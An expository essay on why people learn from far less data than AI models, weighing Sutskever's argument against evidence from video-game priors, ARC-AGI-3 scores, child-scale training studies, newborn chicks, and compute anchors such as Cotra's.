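The ancestors of people have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, but nobody wrote a computer program until the nineteenth century. Ilya Sutskever thinks this difference reveals what kind of help evolution gave people. In November 2025 he put an argument to Patel that runs roughly as follows:

1. People may learn ancient skills such as seeing and walking quickly because evolution gave them a strong prior, here meaning an inherited inductive bias.
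2. Mathematics and coding are too recent for evolution to have built in a prior for them.
3. People still learn both from little data, and what they learn is reliable and robust.
4. So people may just have "better machine learning, period".

Teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours, but they rely on eyesight, which evolution may have prepared, so Sutskever doesn't base this argument on driving. For coding, his example is two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel agree that the second will have the better career. Sutskever compares models to the first, because developers train them on every competition problem they can find and then generate more.

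He cautions that human neurons may do more computing than researchers assume. If so, it could be harder to make machines learn as efficiently as people, even for engineers who knew how people learn. He still thinks people show that a better principle of learning exists, but he declined to describe the one he has in mind.

The argument's weak point is the step to its conclusion, because the second premise rules out only a prior made for mathematics. Priors made for older tasks could still help with mathematics, or people could learn it quickly because of what they learned earlier in life.

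### Taking familiar cues out of a video game

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people depend on what they already know. They gave 40 people a simple platform game with no instructions, and the players finished it in just under a minute, with about 3,000 inputs. Another 40 played the same game with unfamiliar textures instead of pictures and needed two minutes and 6,500 inputs. A reinforcement-learning agent built to explore out of curiosity needed about four million inputs for either version. Changing the pictures cut people's advantage over the agent from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold.

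For the main experiment, the researchers made a larger game in which the player must fetch a key and take it to a door. They recruited 120 people for each version of the game. Each person played only one version, and nobody knew the goal beforehand.

| Version of the game | Average minutes | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
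| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Disguised empty space, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks hidden among coloured decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All visual cues about objects removed | 20 | 40 |

Turning gravity sideways or reversing the arrow keys raised the time only to about three minutes. Knowing what a key is for also mattered. In the original game, nearly everyone reached the key before the door, but only 42 of 120 did when plain blocks replaced the objects.

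The most useful expectations were very general: that distinct objects are worth investigating, and that things that look alike behave alike. Dubey and colleagues point out that babies acquire these early. They have some notion of an object by two months and group things by similarity at three to five months, but recognise individual objects quickly only at 18 to 24 months. We would expect this order if evolution supplied the general expectations and experience supplied the specific ones, but also if babies learned everything, starting with whatever is useful most often.

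To check whether the altered games were simply harder to see, the researchers gave the agent similar versions of the small game. It did as well as before on all of them except the one where no two platforms looked alike, which took it nearly twice as many inputs. They attribute this exception to the agent's convolutional layers, which have the same expectation built in. The input counts are averages over only the runs in which the agent succeeded.

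People took 11 times as long with every object cue gone. At the pace of the simple game, 20 minutes is about 60,000 inputs, still roughly a sixtieth of what the agent needed for a smaller game. Knowledge of objects therefore explains a good part of human speed on this task, but probably not all. The rest could come from the better learning that Sutskever has in mind, or from other knowledge, since the players still knew that things fall, that the left arrow usually means left, and that games have goals.

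People also did not learn very well without their cues. Many said they finished only by memorising the level, and so many gave up that the researchers more than doubled the pay. The researchers had played an earlier version of the game hundreds of times, but they still found it extremely hard when they also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys.

### New games for people and language models

Dubey and colleagues' agent started with no knowledge of the world, so it is a poor guide to current models, which start with a great deal. In March, Chollet (2026) introduced a better test, ARC-AGI-3. It consists of unfamiliar puzzle games that avoid language and specialist facts and use only "core knowledge", such as the notion of an object. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares and a list of legal moves, and has to work out the rules and the goal by acting.

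A model's ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people playing for the first time. A score of 100 percent means finishing every level of every game at least as efficiently as the human baseline, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, set the baseline by having about 500 members of the public play. It first used the second-best player on each level, but this made luck too important, as ARC Prize explains in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. The baseline is now the median among players who completed the level. This excludes people who got stuck, so the typical person would score somewhat below 100 percent.

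The scores below are from ARC Prize's *Results*, Zeng and colleagues, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. In the standard test, a model can keep only the notes it writes, while in the other set-up it also keeps its earlier reasoning.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Notes only | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March | 0.51% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.78% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
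| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The second set-up seems the fairer comparison with people, because people remember what they were thinking a moment ago. In one such run, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model beat the human baseline on 96 percent of levels and used about half as many actions on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead of machines in this kind of efficiency.

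Models can learn new games without changing their weights. Zeng and colleagues raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.33 to 95.35 percent by changing only the software around it. That software has the model write each game's rules as a program and test them against what happens in the game. They reran the games that went badly and kept the better score. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports 75.56 percent on the public leaderboard for a system built on an open model that ran on a single graphics card. The system learned each game only through its context and its own files.

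These results weaken Sutskever's inference more than his premises. After slow training on a lot of data, a model can learn an unfamiliar game in fewer actions than most people. So learning a new task quickly is not, by itself, evidence of a better learning rule, because good preparation can produce the same speed, as it did in Wang and colleagues' networks. People are still remarkable because their preparation takes much less data.

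But the games are a narrow test. ARC Prize notes that they have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and does not claim that GPT-6 Astra has general intelligence. Each game also ends quickly, so the score doesn't show whether a model could keep a new skill for years. And the games may be less new to the models than to the people. Sutskever told Patel that developers seem to take ideas for training tasks from the tests they want to do well on.

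Some small networks can solve some of these puzzles without pretraining. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a transformer from scratch for an hour and a half on about 1,000 coloured-grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, the original version of the test, with the answers to the test puzzles hidden. It solved 44 percent of that version but only 7 percent of ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor. Faisal mentions a network of 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, that reached 35.69 percent on ARC-AGI-2, where the best large models score above 95. Pretraining evidently helps a lot with new puzzles, though it isn't the only way to make progress on them.

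### Reading with an older brain

One reply to Sutskever is that people learn new skills with brain circuits that evolved for older ones. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen call this neuronal recycling. In their theory, people learn a cultural invention by reusing a part of the cortex that already does something similar, and that part's existing abilities limit the form the invention can take.

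Reading is their main example. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, yet in people who can read, a patch on the underside of the left visual cortex, called the visual word form area, responds strongly to written words. It is in much the same place in all of them. In the Scientific American interview *The Brain and the Written Word*, Dehaene says that in people who cannot read, this region responds more strongly to pictures of objects and faces. It is also especially sensitive to small features of natural outlines, such as the Y where a branch forks. He suspects that people built their letters from such shapes.

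If he is right, writing changed to suit the brain rather than the other way round. The same could be true of mathematical notation and programming languages, which people also design for other people to learn. A new invention can then suit a brain that evolved long before it, so Sutskever's second premise gives his conclusion less support.

Recycling also has to explain why words end up in that patch. People look straight at both words and faces, so the inherited map of the visual field, which may help to place face patches, cannot explain why words and faces end up in different places, but connections to other brain areas might. Saygin, Osher and Norton (2016), in *Connectivity precedes function in the development of the visual word form area*, scanned children at five, before they could read, and again at eight. The word area developed between the two scans, and each child's connections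 at five predicted where it would be.

Five-year-olds have been looking at letters for years, even if they cannot read them. *Innate connectivity patterns drive the development of the visual word form area* (Li, Osher and colleagues, 2020) therefore examined scans of 40 babies less than a week old. Activity in the language areas was more closely linked to activity in the future word area than to activity in the future face or scene areas. The link with the word area was no closer than the link with the object areas, except in an exploratory analysis of the two best-known language areas, Broca's and Wernicke's.

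The review *The reading brain* suggests that these connections have an older use, matching speech sounds to the sight of a speaker's lips and gestures. Schooling seems to add to them. *Connectivity of the Human Number Form Area* found that the word area's distinctive link with Broca's area emerged at about age six and kept strengthening until 20, which fits poorly with the exploratory result in newborns.

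An inborn connection of this kind belongs to the architecture, a in the first section's notation. It gives reading a place in the brain but carries no knowledge of letters, so it fits architecture search better than pretraining. It may also make reading easier to learn, but the scans don't establish this, because better readers have a stronger link with Broca's area and reading itself could have strengthened it.

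Recycling also conflicts less with Sutskever's conclusion than it first seems to. Reading resembles recognising objects and listening to speech, but programming doesn't so obviously resemble any older skill. The less a new skill resembles an old one, the more flexible the reused brain circuits have to be. Circuits flexible enough to handle tree branches, grammar and computer code would be hard to distinguish from a general ability to learn.

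### What a learner brings to the first lesson

A simpler reply, raised in the first section, is that a teenager learning to drive doesn't start from nothing. Before her ten hours of lessons, a sixteen-year-old has been awake for more than 80,000 hours, and she can understand an instructor. The roads, signs and controls were designed for people like her. Dubey and colleagues' players had similar help from culture, because people have to learn that keys open doors.

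The same goes for the student who practises programming for only 100 hours. Patel asked Sutskever what this student had done beforehand that corresponds to a model's training. Sutskever answered that the student simply has "it", and said he had known someone like that at university. But such a student has normally had more than ten years of schooling, much of it in mathematics, so we can't tell from this example how much of the fast learning is due to talent and how much to preparation.

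Earlier learning explains why people learn so well in the last ten or 100 hours, but it doesn't explain how they learn so much in the years before, from far less data than self-driving cars have needed.

### Open problems and the data behind them

Since Sutskever made his argument, AI systems have gone beyond repeating what people wrote and have solved some of the best-known problems in mathematics. Faisal mentions OpenAI's proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude.

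Sutskever's third premise is that people need little data to become good at mathematics. Somebody who read for eight hours a day for 20 years, at 250 words a minute, would read just under 900 million words. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model trained on about 38,000 times as many tokens. Both totals include text that isn't mathematics or code.

Skill at mathematics also did not guarantee quick learning elsewhere. GPT-5.6 Sol had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks of points and lines, when it scored 7.78 percent on ARC-AGI-3. The low score puzzled its developers, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of it to the test set-up, which did not let the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next.

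## What machines learn from a child's share of data

People need far less data than models do to prepare for a new task. To find out whether people's preparation depends on inherited knowledge, researchers can train a network with no evolutionary history on roughly the experience of one child or young animal, then test what it has learned.

If the network learns a skill, the child's data must contain enough information to teach it. The child might still have inherited the skill, but she need not have. Failure is harder to interpret because the network may lack knowledge the child inherited, have a weaker learning rule, or miss part of the child's experience. A network trained on recorded video, for example, cannot pick up a toy or make a parent laugh.

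Success shows only that a learner can do without useful starting weights, because engineers still choose the network's architecture, learning rule and objective.

### Learning to see

The SAYCam videos come from head cameras that three young children wore for an hour or two a week. In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, Orhan and Lake (2023) trained separate networks on each child's video (194, 141 and 137 hours). They mainly used vision transformers, which have weaker built-in assumptions about images than convolutional networks. The networks learned, without labels, to produce similar outputs for different versions of the same frame, such as two crops.

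Orhan and Lake then tested the networks on nine tasks, including naming objects, recognising places and outlining things in a picture. For most tasks, they used labels to train one extra layer that read out what the network had learned. On average, the networks reached 65 to 70 percent of the performance of one trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million photographs. An untrained network reached 19 percent. A convolutional network did about as well as the transformers, so its stronger assumptions brought little benefit here.

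The networks trained on children's video were worse at separating objects from their backgrounds. When a related network had to complete the bottom half of a picture, it usually got the colours and rough outlines right but could not draw convincing legs on a dog. The three children's recordings together cover only about 40 days of waking life, so more video might help. But the networks also had an advantage from their training method, which cropped and recoloured the frames to teach them that an object stays the same when its position or colour changes. Orhan and Lake say it is unclear whether people have anything equivalent.

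In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) got much better results by changing the objective. They used 868 hours from BabyView, a newer and larger collection of head-camera videos. Their network is given one whole frame and a tenth of another, recorded less than half a second later, and is trained to predict the rest of the later frame. The whole frame shows what everything looks like, so the network can use the fragments of the later one to infer what has moved.

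The researchers can then query the network by altering its input. To find which parts of a picture belong to a cup, for example, they shift a small patch of the cup and see what else the network predicts will move. With such queries, the network was more than 90 percent accurate at judging which of two points was further away. It tracked motion in real videos about as well as networks trained with labels, and did about as well as some of them at separating objects. Its short-term predictions were also nearly perfect in most tests of simple physics, such as a hand pushing one object into another.

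Training on 132 hours from a single child worked almost as well, even when the network saw the clips only once and in roughly the order they happened. But performance fell a lot when the researchers hid equal shares of both frames, so the network's success depended on a well-chosen objective. It also depended on queries that people wrote by hand. Aw and colleagues suggest that evolution may have supplied equivalents of both, in programs compact enough to pass through the genomic bottleneck. That idea fits the comparison with architecture search and reward functions much better than the one with pretraining.

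### Learning words from one child

*Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a network could learn what words refer to, using 61 hours of SAYCam video from one child aged 6 to 25 months, with 37,500 transcribed utterances. The video covered about 1 percent of the child's waking experience over that period.

One part of the model turned each video frame into a list of numbers, and another part did the same for each utterance. Training made the two lists more similar if the frame and utterance came from the same moment, and less similar if they did not. In the test, the model had to match a word to one of four pictures, so guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

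The model scored 61.6 percent on 22 common words when the pictures came from the child's own videos. CLIP, a similar model trained on 400 million pictures and captions from the web, scored 66.7 percent. When the researchers shuffled the training data so that words no longer matched their frames, the model's score fell to 26.7 percent. The model had therefore learned from the match between what the child saw and what the child heard.

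The model did much worse on photographs of unfamiliar examples against a white background, scoring 34.7 percent on 64 words, while CLIP scored 99.4 percent. Children aged 18 to 24 months understand about 300 words on average and can recognise a spoon or shoe they have not seen before.

In *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, Vong and Lake (2025) repeated the experiment with all three SAYCam children. On 41 words, the best models for the three children scored 51, 49 and 43 percent on pictures from each child's own videos. The lowest score was for a child whose parents often talked to each other about things out of view. Using 3.5 times as much video of the first child raised accuracy on the original 22 words only from about 57 to 63 percent.

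These models went through their data many times, which a child cannot do. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) reports that a model can learn words from a single pass through the video in its original order. *Objects Before Words* (2026) instead added a built-in tendency to follow objects from frame to frame, which improved accuracy by 2.6 percentage points over Vong and colleagues' model.

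### Better eyes and clearer references

In *EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026), two kinds of model learned vision and language from 863 hours of BabyView. They scored 53.6 and 50.5 percent on a test of words and sentences where guessing scores 50 percent. Models trained on ordinary large datasets scored between 79 and 93 percent.

One reason is that people often talk about things a child is not looking at. The same two kinds of model scored 66.5 and 61.9 percent after training on a similar amount of captioned photographs. The better model still scored 61.2 percent when Lin and colleagues gave three quarters of the photographs the wrong captions. This suggests mismatched speech is only part of the problem with BabyView, and that the video itself is hard to learn from.

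Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, separated these problems using 2,441 hours of BabyView from 48 children, or about seven months of waking life. They trained models to connect words with pictures and varied the data used to train the models' vision. With vision trained on 1.7 billion internet images, the best model scored 81.6 percent on new photographs of 60 objects. Models with vision trained only on BabyView scored above chance but far below that model.

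| Study | Hours of video | What the test pictures showed | Score (%) | Chance (%) | Large-data model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vong and colleagues | 61 | The child's own surroundings | 61.6 | 25 | 66.7 |
| Vong and colleagues | 61 | New objects | 34.7 | 25 | 99.4 |
| Vong and Lake | About 500, split between three children | Each child's own surroundings | 43–51 | 25 | – |
| Lin and colleagues | 863 | New objects and scenes | 50.5–53.6 | 50 | 79–93 |
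| Frank and colleagues, with internet-trained vision | 2,441 | New objects | 81.6 | 25 | – |

The vision weights trained on internet images contained no words, yet they made words much easier to learn. As starting weights, they sped up learning without giving a head start. A child could have inherited part of her good vision or learned it before her first words. But the internet images included many things no ancestor ever saw, so the experiment does not show that evolution could supply equally good vision.

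Frank and colleagues also used another AI model to pick out the frames in which an utterance referred to something in view. Training on those frames alone, a tenth of the total, raised the best score to 88.8 percent. A child who can tell what an adult is looking at or pointing to could concentrate on similar moments, and toddlers who are more sensitive to such cues tend to learn words faster. An inherited interest in other people's attention could therefore greatly reduce the data a child needs, without containing any knowledge of words.

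### A hundred million words of text

The BabyLM challenge largely sets vision aside and tests what models can learn mainly from text. Since 2023, its organisers have limited the training text to 100 million words in one track and 10 million in another. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes a further limit of about ten passes through the text. The standard corpus of 100 million words only partly resembles a child's experience. It includes 29 million words from recordings of speech to children, but also film subtitles and 15 million words of Simple English Wikipedia.

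The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, learned both to predict the next word and to fill in missing words. Winners in 2025 included a diffusion model, which learns to restore corrupted text, and a model that, like DeepSeek-V4, uses only some of its sub-networks for each token. Another winner learned through reinforcement learning on its exchanges with a larger teacher model. The teacher had trained on far more words than a child hears, so the student's word count understates the data behind it. Curricula were again the most popular approach, but new architectures and objectives worked better.

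*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* reports that the small models that won the first round scored higher on the challenge's tests than models trained on trillions of words. Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025) found that models from the 2024 round had learned a wide range of grammatical constructions. Much of grammar therefore seems learnable from about as many words as a child hears, without inherited knowledge of it.

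However, models of this size only partly learn how a question word relates to a missing part of the sentence, as "what" does in "What did she buy?" They often fail to apply the pattern to other constructions. People still do better than much larger models on many language tests.

In-context learning is a more serious gap. Charpentier and colleagues wanted to test models by giving them a task in a prompt, but found that the models had too little training data to do this reliably. They cite evidence that the necessary circuits appear only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least 25 times the size of the larger corpus. On this evidence, a child's share of text is too little to build these circuits with current methods, and Karpathy considers them the most valuable product of pretraining. Children can follow a new instruction after hearing far fewer words, so they must get this ability from something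 else, such as inherited structure or the rest of their experience.

### Children learn faster as they go

Children also differ from models in how their learning speeds up. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, analysed parents' reports of the words used by 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In a simplified form, his model is

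odds that a child says a given word ∝ age^κ

If κ is 1 and a child hears words at a steady rate, each hour of listening counts equally. Frank's estimates of κ were between 10.6 and 13.3. At 10.6, a child's odds of saying a given word at 22 months are 2.7 times her odds at 20 months, although she has heard only 10 percent more speech.

Frank then trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, about as much as a three-year-old has heard. The models' equivalent of κ was close to 1. The video models show a similar contrast. One-year-olds have had more hours of experience than these models and still recognise few of the words in Frank and colleagues' test, but they improve very quickly during their second year.

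This acceleration looks much more like faster learning than a head start. Evolution could be responsible if the acceleration comes from memory and attention maturing on an inherited schedule. Children could also be learning how to learn, for example by using familiar words to work out new ones. Parents' reports cannot separate these explanations. They also measure what children say, so some of the acceleration may come from children getting better at speaking.

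### Raising chicks and networks in the same room

Researchers never know exactly what a child has experienced. Justin Wood's laboratory avoids this problem by studying newborn chicks. *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021) explains that chicks can walk on their first day and need no parental care. The researchers can hatch them in darkness and raise them alone in a chamber where the only object is an image on a screen. They can then build a virtual copy of the chamber and train a network on what it would see there. This comparison is cleaner than one with children because the researchers control everything the chick sees from its first exposure to light.

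In the main experiment, each chick grew up with a single virtual object, which it saw from a limited range of angles. Chicks imprint on such an object and stay close to it, so the researchers later showed it on one screen and an unfamiliar object on another, and measured where the chick spent its time. Turning the familiar object could change its image more than replacing it with the unfamiliar one. The chicks still recognised it from the familiar angle and from all 11 new ones.

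*Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023) reports that transformers trained without labels on images from the virtual chamber could also recognise the object from new angles, even though they had no strong built-in assumptions about vision. On this task, transformers did not need more visual data than a newborn animal, although they are usually thought to need especially large amounts.

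The transformers still relied on assumptions. Their objective used time as a teaching signal, for example by treating images seen close together in time as related. This assumption is very helpful in a room with one object, where successive images usually show the same thing from slightly different angles. The training images also came from a simulated agent moving around the chamber, so the programmers determined which views the transformers received when they chose how the agent moved. A real chick's views depend partly on its inherited tendency to stay near the object.

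Machines did worse when they had to control their own movement. In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023), artificial agents explored the virtual chamber and learned from rewards for curiosity. They developed a preference for the object, much like imprinting, but tended to recognise it only from familiar angles, while almost all the chicks could recognise it from new ones. The transformers' success shows that the images contain enough information, but not that an artificial agent controlling its own movement can yet learn as well as a chick.

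Chicks also seem to know something that their visual experience could not have taught them. *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024) reports two experiments, with eight chicks in each, that tested whether chicks expect a hidden object to continue to exist where it disappeared. Some chicks grew up in a virtual world where objects never passed behind one another. Others repeatedly saw objects disappear behind one screen and reappear from behind another. Both groups behaved as if hidden objects stay where they disappeared.

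This is strong evidence for inherited knowledge, despite the small number of chicks. Spontaneous activity in the egg might prepare a chick to detect edges or motion, but it is hard to see how it could teach a chick about hidden objects. The result does not settle whether the human cortex learns from scratch, because bird brains are organised differently and the knowledge could be in a region that Byrnes already considers innate. Matching networks have not yet been given the same test. Aw and colleagues' network compares only two frames at a time, so it has no memory of an object that has been out of sight for longer.

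### Which skills machines have learned

The table sorts the skills by what networks have learned from roughly a child's or a chick's share of experience.

| Skill | Result so far |
|---|---|
| Judging depth and motion, separating objects, short-term physics | Learned, with a carefully chosen objective and hand-written queries |
| Recognising one object from new angles | Learned from supplied images, but mostly not by agents that had to explore |
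| General visual categories | Partly learned, at 65 to 70 percent of the ImageNet model's performance |
| Common grammatical constructions | Largely learned from 100 million words or fewer |
| Grammar linking distant parts of a sentence | Partly learned |
| Matching words to new examples of objects | Poorly learned, unless the model's vision comes from much more data |
| Learning a new task from a prompt | Not reliably learned |
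| Learning words faster with experience | Not learned by standard language models |
| Expecting hidden objects to continue to exist | Untested in these networks |
| Learning words while handling objects and interacting with people | Untested, because the video models only watch recordings |

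## What each analogy predicts about machine sample efficiency

Networks trained on as much experience as a child gets learn only part of what a child learns. Each comparison with evolution implies a different explanation of what these networks lack, and therefore a different prediction about how machines could learn from less data.

### Four forecasts

If evolution is pretraining, the trillions of tokens in a training set substitute for the ancestral experience that a machine lacks. A model needs this pretraining only once, and should then learn each new task from about as much practice as a person needs. A network that starts with random weights should not match a child when trained on a child's data, however good its design, because it lacks the weights a child inherits.

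If evolution is architecture search, every child starts with untrained weights, and machines need huge data sets because their designs are poor. A machine with the right architecture and rewards should need only as much data as a person gets in a lifetime, even if its weights start out random.

If evolution is meta-learning, a better learning rule should speed up learning on tasks that have little in common, such as grammar and juggling. The rule contains no knowledge of either, so there is no reason to expect it to help more with one than the other.

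Byrnes's view also predicts that engineers can reach human efficiency without copying evolved knowledge of the world, because if the cortex starts out useless and still learns quickly, its efficiency comes from an algorithm. They would need to write a similar algorithm and give the machine some built-in rewards.

| Forecast | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Pretraining: a pretrained model learns new tasks about as fast as a person | Pretrained models go on needing far more practice than people, or a network with random weights matches a child on a child's data |
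| Architecture search: a good enough design needs only a lifetime's data | Better designs stop reducing the data needed, and only knowledge in the starting weights reduces it further |
| Meta-learning: a better rule speeds up unrelated tasks | Each new rule speeds up only the kind of task that researchers used to find it |
| Learning from scratch: human efficiency without evolved knowledge | Newborns turn out to have useful cortical weights, and machines cannot match people without an equivalent |

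Architecture search and learning from scratch make the same prediction about a network with random weights. They can differ on how people will find the design, since Byrnes expects engineers to write most of it, while the search comparison, taken literally, suggests a long automated search. Pretraining and meta-learning both predict that a pretrained model will learn new tasks quickly, because pretraining can build learning procedures as well as store facts. Researchers could distinguish the two with a task where the stored facts don't help.

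Only the pretraining analogy's prediction is easy to test now. The others concern designs, rules and algorithms that researchers may not have found yet, so a failure can always be blamed on the particular one they tried.

### Saving data and saving compute

A method can save data, or it can save compute, the arithmetic a computer performs during training. To measure a saving in data, *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) starts with a reference method and fits a curve showing how its loss, or prediction error, falls as it gets more examples. If D(S) is the number of examples the reference method would need to match method S, then

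data saving of S₂ over S₁ = D(S₂)/D(S₁)

A tenfold saving in data means the new method learns as much from 100 million tokens as the old one would from a billion, though it may use far more compute. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) distinguishes training runs limited by compute, by data and by model size. More compute does little for a data-limited run unless someone finds a way to get more out of the same text.

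Brains seem to do far more computation on each piece of data than machines do. A common estimate is that a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, though it could be wrong by several powers of ten. Over ten years that is about 3 × 10²³ operations, or 3 × 10¹⁵ for each of the 100 million words a child might hear. Training a network takes roughly six operations per active weight per token. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model has 49 billion active weights, so training it took about 3 × 10¹¹ operations per token, a ten-thousandth of the brain's figure per word. The comparison is rough because most of the brain's work has nothing to do with language, but it suggests that people may be efficient with data partly because they do so much computation on each piece of it.

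### What it would cost to repeat evolution

Estimates of how much compute human-level AI requires vary enormously with the choice of comparison. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. (TAI, or transformative AI, is AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.) Three of the report's anchors, or reference points, came from the biology of learning and evolution.

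| Anchor | What a developer has to match | Rough number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain learning from birth to about 30 | 10²⁴ |
| Genome | A search for as many numbers as the genome has bytes, with each trial lasting a lifetime | 10³³ |
| Evolution | All the nervous systems that have existed since neurons evolved | 10⁴¹ |

The lifetime anchor assumes 10¹⁵ operations a second for 10⁹ seconds, or 10²⁴ operations in total. It suits architecture search and learning from scratch, if somebody already has the design. The genome anchor, which is close to the meta-learning comparison, treats the genome as the thing being trained. The genome has about 750 million bytes, and it can be evaluated only after its carrier has lived. Allowing one lifetime of computation for each byte gives roughly 10³³ operations, though Cotra's own calculation was more elaborate. The evolution anchor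 assumes that developers would have to repeat all of evolution, in which animals performed about 10²⁵ operations a second for a billion years.

Cotra gave these anchors only a quarter of the total weight, with 5 percent for the lifetime anchor and 10 percent for each of the others. Most of the rest went to estimates of how much data a network about as powerful as a brain would need. Those estimates are closer to the pretraining comparison because they assume developers will train one very large model on a lot of data.

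In a 2021 essay subtitled *The Trick That Never Works*, Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the approach, arguing that brains and machines use computation so differently that the brain's total is a poor guide to what a machine will need. In 2022 Cotra moved the median forecast for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040, further from the later dates implied by the largest anchors.

Developers have since passed the lifetime anchor. By the same rule of six operations per weight, DeepSeek-V4 took about 10²⁵ operations, ten times the lifetime figure. It also trained on tens of thousands of times more text than a person could read, so matching a brain's compute did not make it as data-efficient as a brain. A run of 10³³ operations would be 100 million times larger, far beyond any existing data centre, and AI systems have begun proving famous conjectures without one. The genome and evolution anchors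 therefore look much too high as estimates of the compute that useful AI requires. They could still be relevant to the compute needed to find a learner as data-efficient as a person, which nobody has yet done.

Cotra also expected better algorithms to halve the compute needed every two to three years. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the best public methods and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better models cut the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 3.7, and better data cut it by a factor of 12. If the two gains multiply, the compute needed fell 44-fold in six years, halving about every 13 months.

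### Pope's objection

Quintin Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that evolution's use of computation was "shockingly inefficient". If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation. Then the animal dies, its learning disappears, and natural selection makes one slight change to the species. AI developers instead train one large model and keep the weights, and OpenAI tuned parts of GPT-4's training on models that used 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4.

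Pope was answering a claim that AI will suddenly outpace its training process, as human culture outpaced evolution. The objection also counts against the evolution anchor, because nearly all of the 10⁴¹ operations went into learning that was not passed on. An engineer who could preserve even a little of that learning would need far fewer operations.

But an inefficient search can still find something that is hard to find by other means. Pope shows that 10⁴¹ is a poor estimate of the compute needed to find a good learning algorithm, but not that the real figure is low. Sample efficiency is also a property of the inner learner, so it can't be inferred from the inefficiency of evolution's outer loop.

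Pope's account of human success includes cultural transmission, which all the comparisons neglect. Before culture, each generation had to learn everything again. People now pass on some of what they learn, so the next generation gets better training data. For example, a child who hears a clear explanation of fractions does not need to work them out from many examples. Pope estimates that even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn is passed on, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. In the notation of the first section, culture improves D, which no genome contains.

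Patel and Han's results fit this emphasis on data, since better text saved more compute than six years of improvements to architectures, optimisers and starting weights. This is evidence against the hope that a little more architecture search would close the gap. But the models were small, trained with at most 10¹⁹ operations, and Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps large models less. They add that much research on models has aimed to make huge training runs possible, a benefit that tests on small models cannot measure. The experiments also measured compute, so they don't show how much less text a better architecture needs.

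### Getting more from the same text

Kim, Kotha and colleagues measured data savings directly in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025). They note that the compute used for pretraining grows about fourfold a year, while the text on the web grows by 3 percent. So they fixed the text at 200 million tokens, put no limit on compute and tested how far they could reduce the loss.

Kim and colleagues tried the usual methods of repeating the text and enlarging the network. When they took either too far, the network began to memorise the text, and its predictions on new text got worse. A network with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million.

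Their first remedy was much stronger weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step:

new weight = (1 − step size × decay) × old weight + change from learning

The standard weight decay is 0.1, but the best value for the largest network was 3.2. At a step size of 0.001, each weight then shrinks by 0.32 percent per step instead of 0.01 percent, so the network keeps only what the text repeatedly reinforces. With this change, larger networks always performed better. The trend suggested that the loss would approach 3.43 as network size increased without limit.

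They then trained several networks separately and averaged their predictions, which is called ensembling. An ensemble of three networks with 300 million weights each did better than the projected limit for a single network of any size. One explanation is that text contains many overlapping clues, and each network tends to learn a different subset of them. With settings chosen for large ensembles, the projected limit fell to 3.27.

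An extrapolation to unlimited compute suggests that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to match the performance of larger networks combined in larger ensembles. No network reached that performance. But when Kim and colleagues trained one small network to imitate an ensemble of eight, it kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement.

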